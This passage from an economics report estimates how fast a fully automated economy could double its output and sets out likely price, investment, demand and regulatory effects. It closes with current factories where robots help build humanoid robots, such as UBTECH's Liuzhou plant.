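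The last column is probably too high. The survey covers only manufacturing, so Binder uses employees' average working week for mining (46 hours) and construction (40 hours). Many mines already work several shifts, so their equipment is idle less than this implies. Binder also assumes that machines wear out with age, regardless of use. If wear depended entirely on use, growth would be about 2.5 percentage points slower in the middle column and 9 points slower in the last.

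Doubling the equipment needed for mining, oil and gas is meant to cover both poorer ores and a switch to clean power, but it is enough only for the ores. As the previous section reported, the economy would grow at only 0.45 a year if it ran on solar plants with four hours of batteries. By a rough calculation, construction lags would lower that to about 0.40 a year, or a doubling every 21 months.

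### Construction lags

A construction lag is the time between committing materials to a plant and its first output. Most factories take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Builders buy steel and machinery as they go, so the average purchase is made about half the building time before first output. Binder's six-month lag for buildings therefore corresponds to a one-year project. Binder's lag for equipment is one month.

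At present interest rates, a two-year wait adds about 10 percent to the cost of a plant. It adds far more in an economy that could have doubled in the meantime. Even so, growth in the model is not very sensitive to lags. Suppose the lag is two years for buildings and six months for equipment. This would mean four-year building projects. The growth rate in the middle column then falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the economy doubles every 18 months. Growth doesn't fall further because buildings are only about half of the capital and the economy can start more projects in advance.

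Binder later gave each industry its own lag, from days for cement to a year for ships, and the growth rate hardly changed. These lags cover production time but not time spent in a queue. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, yet buyers now wait years for one. Leaving out queues is reasonable once transformer factories grow along with everything else, but in the first years of an expansion the queues would probably get longer.

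With lags included, the economy doubles in about 1.2 years if plants run around the clock, and in nine months if they never stop.

### Consumption and the mix of industries

The last row of the table accounts for people consuming some of the output. In the standard model, people weigh consumption now against more consumption later. Estimates of how strongly they prefer an even standard of living over time imply that, if they cared about the future almost as much as the present, they would reinvest between half and nearly all of what was left after replacing worn-out equipment. They would reinvest less if they thought a catastrophe likely. Binder's example gives a growth rate of 0.32 a year with plants running round the clock, or a doubling every 2.2 years.

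Competition may push the other way. If two countries start out equal and could each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, then after two years one that does so will produce about twice as much as one that reinvests half. But the model takes saving as given, so it doesn't predict how much people would save.

If the US economy grew at the maximum rate, construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output and machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent. Together with metals, metal products, vehicles and electronics, these industries would rise from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent, so the economy would spend far more on the machinery and buildings needed to make and house robots than on the robots themselves. These shares use present prices, which would change a great deal.

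### Other countries

The result should be similar elsewhere if industrial countries make steel and machinery in much the same way. After the Second World War, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made that assumption when it used American ratios for key industries in its studies of the German economy.

Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 countries, using 2018 data with 45 industries each. Excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures are unreliable, the growth rates range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France. The average of 0.54, a doubling every 1.3 years, equals the American figure in this coarser data. The American result is therefore probably not a quirk of American statistics, although any flaw in the method would affect all 18 countries alike.

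There were no reliable data for China. Binder guessed, in a reply to readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, that Chinese industry could copy itself somewhat faster, because it uses more labour and so less machinery for the same output.

### Changing how things are made

So far, we have assumed that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, with robots doing what workers did. But firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and growth was slow, and they would choose differently if robots did the work and output doubled every year.

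Binder first removed everything industry has only because people work in it, such as offices, payroll departments and the cabs of mining trucks. Binder also assumed that robot crews would build as fast as the fastest crews do now, and that permits would cause no delay. Growth then reaches 0.88 a year, a doubling time of nine and a half months. Binder is most confident about this step.

A machine built to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, since output would grow a billionfold before the machine wore out. Cheaper equipment that lasts a few years would be a better use of steel. Firms could also replace some machinery with robot labour, which Binder estimates would cost about 8 percent of present wages. With both changes and better management, the growth rate would rise to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year, and the economy would double in about six months. Binder's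 figures for how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be made come from an AI model's engineering judgement and are not based on measurements.

Older production methods would speed up growth further. A 1947 steel mill employed many more people than a modern one but needed less capital per tonne. US industry has since replaced workers with machines, and if labour were free, the economy of 1947 could have copied itself more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Binder compared methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for 97 industries whose products have changed little enough, and used the model to find the best. Combining old methods with most of the other changes gives growth of 1.69 to 1.84 a year. If the model uses only goods that can be compared in tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and the only other change is removing what human workers need, growth is 1.12 a year, a doubling in a little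 over seven months.

Binder's overall estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The upper half of that range looks doubtful because Binder assumed that old plants had as much spare capacity as plants did in 2017, but American steelworks were running at full capacity in 1950. The estimate also leaves out depletion and consumption. If people consumed half of the net output, the doubling time would be eight to sixteen months. Solar plants as heavy as today's could not double in less than 13 months, so an economy that doubled every six months would have to burn fossil fuels or use much lighter solar equipment.

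### Simpler estimates

In 2025 Davidson and Hadshar, writing for Forethought, reached a similar answer with much less data. One of their estimates starts from US manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories would add as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth in about two years, which Forethought takes as a first estimate of the doubling time. If new factories started producing as soon as they were built, the stock would double in about 17 months.

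Labour makes up about half the cost of producing equipment, and robots would be cheaper but not free. Forethought expects longer running hours to offset the cost of the robots. It also expects abundant AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less. Its calculation leaves out the power stations and mines that supply the factories, which Binder's tables include. Power stations and mines need more capital than the factories do for each dollar they earn.

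The other estimate compares the cost of a robot with the wages it replaces, and also comes to about a year once it includes the cost of new factories. In Forethought's example, if owners now spread the cost of a factory over ten years and the number of robots has to double in one, the factory cost per robot would be ten times as high. Forethought has less confidence in this method than in the factory calculation.

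The agreement between these figures and Binder's is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder was one of two people who suggested the factory calculation to Davidson and Hadshar, and both estimates use official US figures for what factories produce and own. They also disagree about how much AI could raise output through better management. Forethought estimates that AI could make workers about twice as productive, run firms three times as well and bring twice as many people into manual work, so output might rise about tenfold before any contribution from robots. Binder starts from how much more the best plants produce than the average plant with the same inputs, assumes AI could close about a third of that gap, and gets a gain of roughly 12 percent in manufacturing. Binder's figure is closer to what studies of factories can support.

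Forethought also considers growth that speeds up as manufacturers gain experience. In its survey of past industries, production had to double between one and ten times before costs halved. For computer chips, it took only a fifth of a doubling, and for the economy as a whole it took three. Forethought guesses that robots will take one to five. If robots become half as expensive to make, the same factories can make twice as many, and growth doubles.

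Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles with every three doublings of the stock. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, then take 4.4 years, compared with ten years at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubles only with every five doublings, the thousandfold increase takes 5.8 years. However, one kind of equipment that stayed expensive could slow the growth of everything else. Construction would be the largest industry in Binder's fast-growing economy, and it is not among the industries Forethought lists.

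### The early test on steel

Leontief's method passed a well-known test soon after its invention. In 1945 a government office asked the Bureau of Labor Statistics to estimate postwar demand for equipment. Many people feared a slump, and steel companies expected excess capacity. The Bureau estimated from the 1939 ratios that the country would need at least 98 million tons of steel in 1950 if everyone who wanted a job had one. Leontief reports that the mills produced 96.8 million. A straight line fitted to steel use and industrial production before the war would have overestimated steel production in 1947–51 by 31 percent.

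The test is less impressive than it first appears. The mills were working at full capacity in 1950, so the 96.8 million tons reflect what they could make, and buyers may have wanted more. Barnett's *Specific Industry Output Projections* describes how economists, for a fuller set of projections in 1947, corrected the 1939 ratios for only a few clear changes, such as the replacement of steam locomotives by diesels. The economists presented these projections as the consequences of their assumptions about demand, and expressly not as forecasts.

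The test also concerned materials (the flour in the bakery example), whereas Binder's growth rate depends mostly on the equipment each industry needs in place (the ovens). The equipment ratios are less stable, and the large gap between the first and last columns of Binder's table shows how much they vary with working hours alone. The record on steel is therefore a reason to trust the chain of materials in the calculation, but it provides little evidence about the equipment.

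### Weak points in the calculation

The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it assumes that methods of production stay fixed. Firms could always keep their present methods, so having other methods to choose from could only raise the maximum growth rate, unless a present method stops working at a larger scale, as copper mining might.

Using dollars to stand for tonnes causes errors only where a dollar does not buy the same amount everywhere. If the price of steel doubled, the value of a steelmaker's output and its customers' steel bills would both double, but the number of machines needed to build another machine would stay the same. Ireland's growth rate of 1.14, for example, is too high because multinational companies report profits there that they earned elsewhere, so Irish plants seem to produce a great deal with little equipment.

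A similar distortion may affect all the estimates. National accounts value equipment after depreciation, but an old lathe may have lost most of its value and still cut as much metal as when it was new. An economy that copied itself quickly would consist almost entirely of new equipment at full price. If the average machine had lost a third of its value but none of its usefulness, new capacity would cost 50 percent more than the accounts suggest, which would reduce growth in the two-product economy from 67 to 44 percent.

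Averages can also hide scarce parts. Splitting the economy more finely has so far raised the estimate of US growth. With free labour and present hours, it is 0.54 a year with 45 industries, 0.57 with 71 and 0.61 with 398. But Binder has figures for equipment per dollar of output for only about 70 groups of industries, and each industry takes the figure of its group. The calculation therefore gives a chip plant the same equipment per dollar of output as the average electronics firm, which is certainly too little.

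If 1 percent of each machine, by value, is a component whose makers need twenty times as much equipment as other machine builders, growth in the two-product economy falls from 67 to 59 percent. If the component's makers could not expand by more than 20 percent a year at any price, the whole economy would soon be limited to that rate until engineers found a substitute.

### Possible or likely

All these figures assume that machines can do all the work in mines, power stations, factories and construction. Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were not close to doing everything a person can, but argued that a system able to do any job remotely could also control robots. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate through machines, so the hardware can do skilled work when it is controlled competently.

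However, remote handling has usually been worth its cost only where a person couldn't be present, and the first robots might be slow. A robot working at a tenth of human speed is like a human-speed robot that costs ten times as much. In Binder's calculation with tenfold costs, the economy would still double in about a year and a half with plants running round the clock, before counting lags or depletion. A task that robots could not do at all would slow growth far more, for the reasons that Jones and Tonetti give.

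In a comment on *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a podcast interview with Binder, Grilo (2026) objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but contains "very little about its likelihood". The objection is correct because the tables have no information about when machines will be able to do the work, whether owners will invest or what governments will allow. Binder replies to such doubts that slow adoption would only postpone the growth, and that a few more years make little difference when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Binder also argues that if one country banned the robots, another could build them and become far richer. The tables cannot confirm these arguments about incentives.

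The calculation is more useful for answering the claim that factories and machines take too long to reproduce for an economy to double within a year or two. If machines could do all the work, the equipment industry already uses would be productive enough to double the economy that fast, but only if it were in the right industries, and today most of it isn't. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that power output would take about four years to double for the first time.

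## Prices, competition and investment while the factories multiply

During the first doubling of power output, builders of self-replicating factories would have to buy machinery, metal and building work in the same markets as everyone else. Manufactured goods would probably become very cheap eventually, but for several years many could cost more than they do now, because investors would be competing for the machines that make them.

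### What stays expensive when machines are cheap

Competition pushes the price of a good towards the cost of making one more of it. If machines can copy themselves and do all the work, the remaining cost is for things they can't copy, namely land, ore, energy and building permits, plus license fees for designs. Dercuano's essay *Self replication changes* suggests that factory owners might come to see machine tools as brewers see yeast, which they don't count as wealth because they can always grow more.

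Robert Freitas's *Economic Impact of the Personal Nanofactory* (2006) considers an extreme case in which, after twenty years, nearly every household in a rich country owns a nanofactory. Each machine weighs 10 kilograms, costs $4,400 and makes a kilogram of goods an hour, running half the time for ten years. The purchase price adds 10 cents to each of the 44,000 kilograms it makes. Feedstock gas adds about 70 cents, and taxes, licences, financing and design fees add at least 20, so goods cost about $1 a kilogram. Even if energy and materials were free, they would still cost at least 30 cents. At the time, a good pair of shoes cost about $100 a kilogram and a laptop $1,000, but bread and meat cost only $3 to $5. Freitas therefore expected prices to fall about 100-fold for durable goods and about fivefold for food and other nondurables.

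Even the 10 cents has little to do with the cost of making the machine. At $1 a kilogram, one nanofactory could make another for $10. Freitas assumed that manufacturers would block this, because a customer who can copy the product never has to buy a second one. Seed companies face the same problem with farmers, and survive partly by selling new seed every season. A company that copies its own machines lowers its costs, but its customers benefit only if rivals can copy the machines too.

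Aluminium is an example of how a price can fall a long way when rivals or new processes appear, until input costs stop it. In 1884 it cost $16 a pound, and the rich used it for tableware. A new process cut the price to 19 cents by 1914, and the cost of electricity kept it from falling further.

As goods became cheaper, spending would shift to services, which made up 58 percent of American consumer spending in 2005. Freitas calculated that if households kept buying the same quantities while service prices rose 4 percent a year, services would make up more than 95 percent after twenty years, and overall inflation would slow to 1.4 percent a year. But if nanofactories spread in a single year, the general price level would fall by a third, which Freitas thought governments could offset by giving everyone about $11,600. All this assumes that people still provide the services. If robots did, services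 would become cheap too.

Official statistics could miss much of the change. The economist Philip Trammell points out that real consumption growth averages the growth in each good, weighted by its share of spending, so a good that becomes very cheap hardly counts. If manufactured goods took 4.5 percent of spending, doubling their quantity in a year would add less than 5 percentage points to measured growth. Trammell thinks self-replicating robots could make people vastly more prosperous without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse.

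Owners of scarce things would gain. In one of Freitas's examples, someone covers an acre of cheap rural land with thin solar panels costing $2,900. Over ten years the panels deliver about 4.4 million kilowatt-hours, worth $440,000 at the usual price of 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Freitas expected buyers to bid up the price of such land until it absorbed much of the difference between the cost of the panels and the value of the electricity. That depends on how scarce suitable land is. Empty land is plentiful, and if its owners competed with each other, electricity would become cheaper and the gains would go to the owners of the next scarce thing, such as grid connections. Land in popular places would more clearly rise in value, because cheaper houses would let more people build there. Workers would not be among the gainers under full automation, since Restrepo expects labour's share of income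 to approach zero.

### Specialised plants against machines that copy themselves

Specialised equipment is faster and cheaper at every stage of production, as Adam Smith observed of pin-making, so a machine that can make anything is usually an expensive way to make any particular thing. J. Storrs Hall argues in Foresight Institute's *Limited, expensive nanofactories* that a billion-dollar plant will always out-produce a million-dollar one, which will out-produce a desktop machine. Large plants could therefore make nanofactories long before nanofactories could make each other, and households would own nanofactories much as they own laser printers.

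Hall does see a use for machines that can copy themselves. Two such machines should build one twice as big, with more specialised production lines, and two of those should build a still bigger one. Each generation would work faster than the last. If the first took a year and each later one took half as long as the one before, all of them would be finished within two years. Hall calls this "Zeno's Factory" and says the main constraint is that every generation needs a new design. Robots that copied existing plants would not need new designs, but growth would be slower.

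People on the forum LessWrong had a similar argument about a much simpler machine. The opening post of *Wealth from Self-Replicating Robots* proposes a robot arm that would assemble copies of itself from parts ordered online. Robot arms sell for about twice the cost of their parts, so the poster hoped self-assembled arms would undercut them. One critic replied that 3D printers have not undercut makers of cheap plastic goods, because large factories with specialised equipment have much lower costs. Another asked why a million robots should all be able to build robots when one factory could build them all.

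The proposal's own numbers support the critics. If parts account for half the robot's price, self-assembly can save less than the other half, because the robot would still need engineering and shipping. A rival who automated assembly in an ordinary factory could save just as much.

A third critic argued that improving the self-copying robot step by step would turn it into today's economy, which grows by a few percent a year because copying is hard. The robot's owners would first split it into mining, refining and power-generating robots, then enlarge each one, then add transport between them. This is a good argument against one machine that does everything, but not against a network of specialised plants that together make all their own equipment, which is what Binder's and Forethought's estimates describe. The estimated growth is faster than today's because robots would replace the workers.

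Small general-purpose machines would still outcompete specialised plants in some cases. The original poster lists remote sites such as Mars, where shipping equipment costs too much, products whose demand is small or changes suddenly, and equipment that breaks so often that it needs constant rebuilding. General-purpose machines could also have a temporary advantage when specialised plants cannot expand fast enough. Suppose general-purpose shops start with 1 percent of the capacity of specialised plants but double every six months, while specialised capacity doubles every three years. The shops would match the specialised plants' capacity in about four years. Customers would pay the shops' higher prices until the shortage ended, then return to the specialised plants.

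### How long the first doubling takes

Suppose investors put a fixed share f of the ordinary economy's output each year into a fully automated sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. Let g be the rate at which the sector can copy itself, and k the value of its capital in years of output. If the ordinary economy stays the same size, total output has doubled after

t = ln(1 + gk/f) / g

years. The table gives the result for k = 3, roughly the American ratio.

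| Share of output invested (f) | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 15 years | 8.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 12.5 years | 8 years |

The top row's 13 percent is about what the United States now invests in buildings, housing and equipment, so in that row nearly all investment goes to the new sector. Reducing investment 130-fold makes the first doubling take only about 2.5 to 3.3 times as long, because the sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

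The formula treats all output as interchangeable, even though restaurant meals cannot be used as machine tools. Binder therefore modelled the transition with 71 American industries, each of which can produce only as much as its installed equipment allows. In the model, a planner decides which industries to expand while people keep consuming what they do now. For almost any final goal, such as more electricity or more shoes, the fastest route over a long enough period is to build up the industries that make machines and switch to the goal at the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long journey saves time by detouring to a fast road.

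In this model, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the economy now makes little of either compared with what rapid growth needs. Electricity grows the most slowly of the important industries, because the economy already uses a lot of it and power stations need a lot of capital. At present working hours, with robots and computing at their estimated cost, power output doubles after 4.3 years and again 1.9 years later. The figures in the table below are for plants that run around the clock, and they include construction lags and a limit on the share of output that the economy invests.

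| Share of output invested | Construction lag | First doubling of power output | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years later |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years later |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years later |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years later |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | more than 3.3 years later |

Investing more than about 70 percent would not help, because machinery makers could not expand any faster. Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most, because most of them are in use and houses make poor factories.

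Real investors would probably take longer than the planner, who knows from the first day what to build and has robots that can do every job from the start. But some of the shift towards making machines might happen before full automation, which would shorten the wait. Even on these figures, the economy would not double in its first two years.

### Why goods may become dearer first

In a market economy, owners would move into making machinery because it had become more profitable, which at first would mean that its price had risen. This is why Binder expects physical goods to cost more early in the boom. Machinery now makes up about 1.1 percent of American output. If investors tried to spend another 2 percent of output on it before its makers could expand, and existing customers kept spending as much as before, its price would nearly triple. Imports would limit the rise in one country, but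 not if every country were expanding at once.

Other goods could become more expensive even if their makers already had all the machines they needed. If a machine can produce 60 percent of its own value in new machines each year, using it for anything else is worthwhile only if it earns at least that much, plus enough to cover wear. Suppose machines account for a third of the price of a chair and labour for the rest, and machine owners now need a return of 10 percent a year plus 5 percent for wear. If the return they needed rose to 60 percent, with wear still at 5 percent, the machine part of the price would rise more than fourfold. Even if labour were free, the chair would cost about 1.4 times as much as before. It would become cheap only after machines became cheap.

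Phone buyers saw a small version of this in 2026, because data centres for AI need the same kinds of memory chips as phones and computers. The market research firm IDC estimated in December that supply agreements and AI orders took up about half of the available memory capacity, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026). IDC expected the average smartphone price to rise 28.7 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027, to $682. It expected shipments to fall 14 percent and then 12.6 percent, to 953 million, the fewest since 2012. Memory makers gained from the shortage, and Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) puts the growth in their 2026 revenue at four- to fivefold.

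Part of the rise in the average price comes from makers shipping fewer cheap phones. IDC expected them to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, compared with 533 million in 2025, and expected each major brand to raise its prices by 10 to 30 percent. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that total shipments had already fallen to 255 million phones in the third quarter, 22 percent fewer than a year earlier.

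High prices bring new capacity, but slowly. New memory plants are due in 2028, and IDC expected their output to go first to AI and servers, with no relief for phones before the second half of that year. This weakens the argument that long lead times in chipmaking matter little because firms can start earlier. Memory makers would have had to foresee the demand to start earlier, and IDC did not foresee all of it either. As late as August 2026 it expected phone prices to rise only about 7 percent in 2027, though its forecast for 2026 shipments, in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026), was somewhat lower than its December one.

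Unlike AI data centres, which do not make memory chips, factories that bought up machine tools would soon be making more of them, so a machine tool shortage might end sooner than the memory chip shortage. But a general build-out would strain many industries at once, and customers would have fewer substitutes.

### Who pays for the build-out

Using only its own output, the imaginary sector in the first section doubled every year and took ten years to grow from 0.1 percent of the economy to the size of the rest. If investors also put in 13 percent of the economy's output each year, it would take about four. Outside money matters most at the beginning. With g = 0.6, the sector's own reinvestment exceeds outside investment after about 14 months, however much outsiders contribute. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) describes the same loop for artificial labour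 in general, where investment adds capacity and using that capacity creates income that owners can save and invest again.

Investors may also pay too much for shares. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI “Bubble”*, models an economy that can settle at a low or a high level of capital. At the low level, there is too little AI capital to change much. At the high level, a larger share of income goes to capital owners, who save more the richer they become, and their saving keeps interest rates low enough to sustain the larger stock. The economy never moves from the low level to the high one if investors price shares correctly, but it may if they overestimate returns for a while, because higher share prices lead firms to build more.

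In the model, investors' optimism has to last until the economy has enough capital to keep going without it. Their belief in an extra return shrinks to 1/(1 + ht) of its starting size after t years, where h is how quickly they learn from disappointing results. With h = 0.5, half of it is gone after two years. The amount of optimism the economy needs also falls as capital accumulates. If investors lose faith too early, the economy drifts back to the low level, whereas if they lose faith after the economy no longer needs their optimism, share prices fall but the capital stays.

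In Caballero's model, interest rates rise during the boom and end up lower than before. The investors who financed it bear the losses, and workers end up with higher wages but a smaller share of income. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes a limit on how much AI capital the economy can use. Wages stay flat as machines accumulate until the economy reaches that limit, so the wage gains may not carry over to full automation. A crash would probably still leave useful capital behind. New construction would stop, but new owners could buy the existing power stations and machine shops cheaply. Computer chips would lose their value much sooner.

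### Whether anyone could buy the output

Even when machines do the work, all the output in the national accounts is also somebody's income, so "Ghost GDP" that appears in the accounts but never circulates cannot literally exist. Fortune (2026) describes an essay, which spread in February 2026, that imagines an economy producing Ghost GDP while white-collar workers lose their jobs and owners of computing power grow rich. Demand for what the machines make depends on whether the people who receive the income spend it, invest it or hoard it.

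Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* gives an example in which the owners of the machines hoard their income. On an island, 100 workers spend all their wages on fish and coconuts, and 10 owners want only 10 of each a day. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 fish and coconuts, but they produce only 200 because only the owners can pay.

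Imas then gives a less extreme numerical example. Workers receive 60 percent of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners spend 20 cents, so the average is 62 cents. Fixed spending, which does not depend on income, is 38. Output is 38 divided by 0.38, the unspent share of each extra dollar, or 100. Suppose automation cuts the workers' share of income to 5 percent and prices fall by 30 percent, but people want only slightly more, so fixed spending rises to just 40. People now spend an average of 23.5 cents of each extra dollar, and output falls to 40 divided by 0.765, or about 52. To keep output at 100, lower prices would have to roughly double fixed spending.

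This example leaves out investment. In Imas's version with investment, keeping output at 100 after wages collapse would require investment to rise from 15 percent of output to more than 50. Imas considers this unrealistic unless there are many more profitable things to invest in, and otherwise expects output to fall to about 37. But self-replicating factories would be very profitable investments. The faster build-outs in Binder's model absorb half of output for years, about what Imas's economy would need. Weak consumer demand is therefore a smaller problem than a shortage of machinery while the factories multiply.

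Demand could become a problem later, when owners want to sell consumer goods, or earlier if investors expect those sales to be poor. In principle, machines could keep making machines without any consumers. Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016) imagines a company that turns steel into mining robots and another that uses mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade forever even if nobody else wanted steel or robots, though it is unclear whether a whole economy could run that way. People would not soon run out of things to want, either. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But people without wages would still need some other income to buy these goods.

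Competition alone would not solve this. In the model of *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), firms choose between using AI to replace workers and using it to help them, and which is more profitable depends on how much demand other firms' wages support. Automation can therefore be self-fulfilling, since firms that expect others to replace workers may find it more profitable to do the same. The paper also describes a result by Falk and Tsoukalas, in which each firm keeps all the wages it saves by automating but bears only a small share of the sales lost when workers have less to spend, so firms automate more than is good for them as a group.

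Automation could also shrink the economy by reducing saving. Imas recounts a model by Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the next generation's capital. Long-lasting software pushes down wages, so the young save less and the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 percent at first but ends up 4.2 percent below its starting point. With a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off.

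Imas doubts that either model's conditions would hold in practice, because people keep finding new things to want, automation would probably be gradual, and governments would step in. A public fund that owned shares and paid everyone a dividend, like Alaska's oil-funded one, would keep people spending without taxing new investment. Imas would forbid people to sell their stakes, because some would otherwise end up with neither wages nor capital. Imas still expects weak demand to make growth slower than the models that leave it out predict.

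### Regulation

Governments could slow the build-out by taking longer to approve plants. In Binder's model with half of output invested, lengthening the construction lag from six months to a year delays the first doubling of power output by a year and a half. Binder doubts that bans could do much more than delay the build-out, since builders would move to whichever state or country allowed the robots. With output doubling every year, a country with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as its rival. Even if the United States and China both agreed to a ban, they would have to keep every other country from importing or developing the machines.

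This argument assumes that automated industry could start almost anywhere. At first it could not, because the seed would contain chips, bearings and precision machine tools that only some countries make and could refuse to export. Export controls would weaken as more countries learned to make everything themselves. Forethought also notes that people may choose not to automate all physical work.

Established manufacturers stand to lose and may also push for rules. Freitas expected them to resist machines that customers could copy, and governments to support the manufacturers for their own reasons. A device that could build copies of itself out of air might spread out of control, and even harmless machines give off heat. Freitas calculated that about 10 kilograms of active nanomachinery per person would produce as much waste heat as the planet can absorb without ecological damage, and thought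 this limit might one day become international law.

Limits of this kind create new assets that nobody can copy, such as permits. If a country allowed only fifty new smelters, the permit holders would keep the difference between the high price of metal and the low cost of producing it. They would have a strong reason to lobby against a fifty-first smelter.

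## Factories where robots help to build robots

Nobody has yet built a factory that copies itself, but several companies run plants in which robots help to assemble other robots. Two Chinese companies started up new ones in September 2026. How close these plants come to copying themselves depends on which steps still need people and what has to be brought in from outside.

### Forty-five years of robots assembling robots

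Fanuc's robots have been assembling other robots in Japan since 1981, using parts supplied to them. This is phase A of NASA's scheme, or slightly beyond it. If automatic assembly alone could make the number of machines surge, the number of industrial robots would have surged by now.

The number of robots in factories has grown steadily. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a yearly count by the industry body International Federation of Robotics, reports that the world's factories had 5 million robots in 2025. That was 9 percent more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. If the number keeps growing at 9 percent a year, it would double in about eight years.

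DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja în fabricile* gives the federation's more exact figures of 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 installed during the year. The stock rose by about 420,000, so about 180,000 of the new robots, three in ten, only replaced old ones. The federation expects installations of 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Even if no robots wore out, the stock would take about six years to double, which is also how long Forethought found the last doubling took.

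This record is a limited guide to the future. An ordinary industrial robot welds, lifts or loads in one place, and a factory that has automated its welding does not need more welding robots. A robot that could do most of the jobs in a factory would have far more buyers. Makers of humanoids, which are robots with a roughly human shape, are trying to build one.

### UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou

On 12 September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a humanoid robot plant in the southern city of Liuzhou. Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) gives its capacity as 10,000 robots a year, with one leaving the line every ten minutes. At that pace the plant would make 10,000 robots in about 210 eight-hour days, so UBTECH seems to have planned for a single shift a day. The plant would make about 50,000 a year if it ran around the clock.

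The plant finishes a robot every ten minutes, but testing alone takes more than four hours per robot. At full pace, about 25 robots would therefore be under test at any moment.

UBTECH advertises the plant as "robots building robots", but Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* describes it more modestly. UBTECH's own Cruzr robots, which have a humanlike upper body on wheels, stack and unstack pallets, load parts and carry materials. Driverless vehicles and forklifts move parts between the assembly, testing and storage areas, and software developed with Siemens schedules the work. Ordinary robot arms, lifting aids and rotating worktables do part of the final assembly.

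People do much of the remaining work. A humanoid contains more than 2,000 screws of many sizes, and the robot arms help workers to tighten them, according to Kiến Thức's *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. At full pace, people and arms together would have to drive more than three screws a second. According to the Latvian site mixnews.lv, UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work its robots do on their own. The company's humanoids seem mostly to fetch and carry, while people and conventional machines assemble the new robots.

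UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* reports that the company's robots succeed in 75 percent of laboratory attempts at loading and unloading parts. If a job needed four such operations in a row, a robot would finish it unaided about a third of the time, so somebody has to stand by. UBTECH has also tested having people steer robots from another region over a wireless link. This would take workers off the factory floor but might not reduce the human labour needed to build each robot.

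### XPeng, Agile Robots and Figure

Four days before the Liuzhou opening, the Chinese carmaker XPeng started a production line for its humanoid robot, IRON. The first robot walked off the line by itself. According to Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026), the company says machines do more than 80 percent of the line's "core manufacturing processes".

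That figure is hard to interpret because it depends on which processes XPeng counts as core, and because it measures the share of processes, not the share of work. If eight out of ten steps are automatic but the other two take most of the time, people still do most of the work. *Inside The European Factory Where Robots Are Building Robots* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a Munich plant where robots assemble other robots for the German company Agile Robots, but people still build the hands and do the final assembly. A hand packs many small joints, cables and sensors into very little space, so it would be among the last things a robot learned to build.

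Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled* notes that XPeng has not revealed how many robots its line can make or is making. Production has since moved from the end of 2026 to January 2027, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG IRON Production Set for January 2027, Official Debut Slated for Q2* (2026). The first robots will greet customers in XPeng's shops, present cars, guide visitors, inspect its industrial parks and handle small items. None of these jobs involves making robots, so even a fully automatic XPeng line would still be Direct growth in Zaccone and colleagues' sense.

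The best-known factory job done by a humanoid robot was in a trial at BMW's car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure 02, made by the American company Figure, picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. BMW reported in June 2026 that the robot did this for ten months in 2025 and helped the plant make more than 30,000 X3s. The robot kept pace with a real production line for months, but placing a few parts for a welder is only one small operation among the very many needed to build a car.

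Figure had built more than 350 of the next model by April 2026 and demonstrated a pace of one an hour. At that pace, building 350 robots would take about two weeks of continuous production. Figure kept some of the robots it had built for development and for collecting training data.

### Capacity, sales and prices

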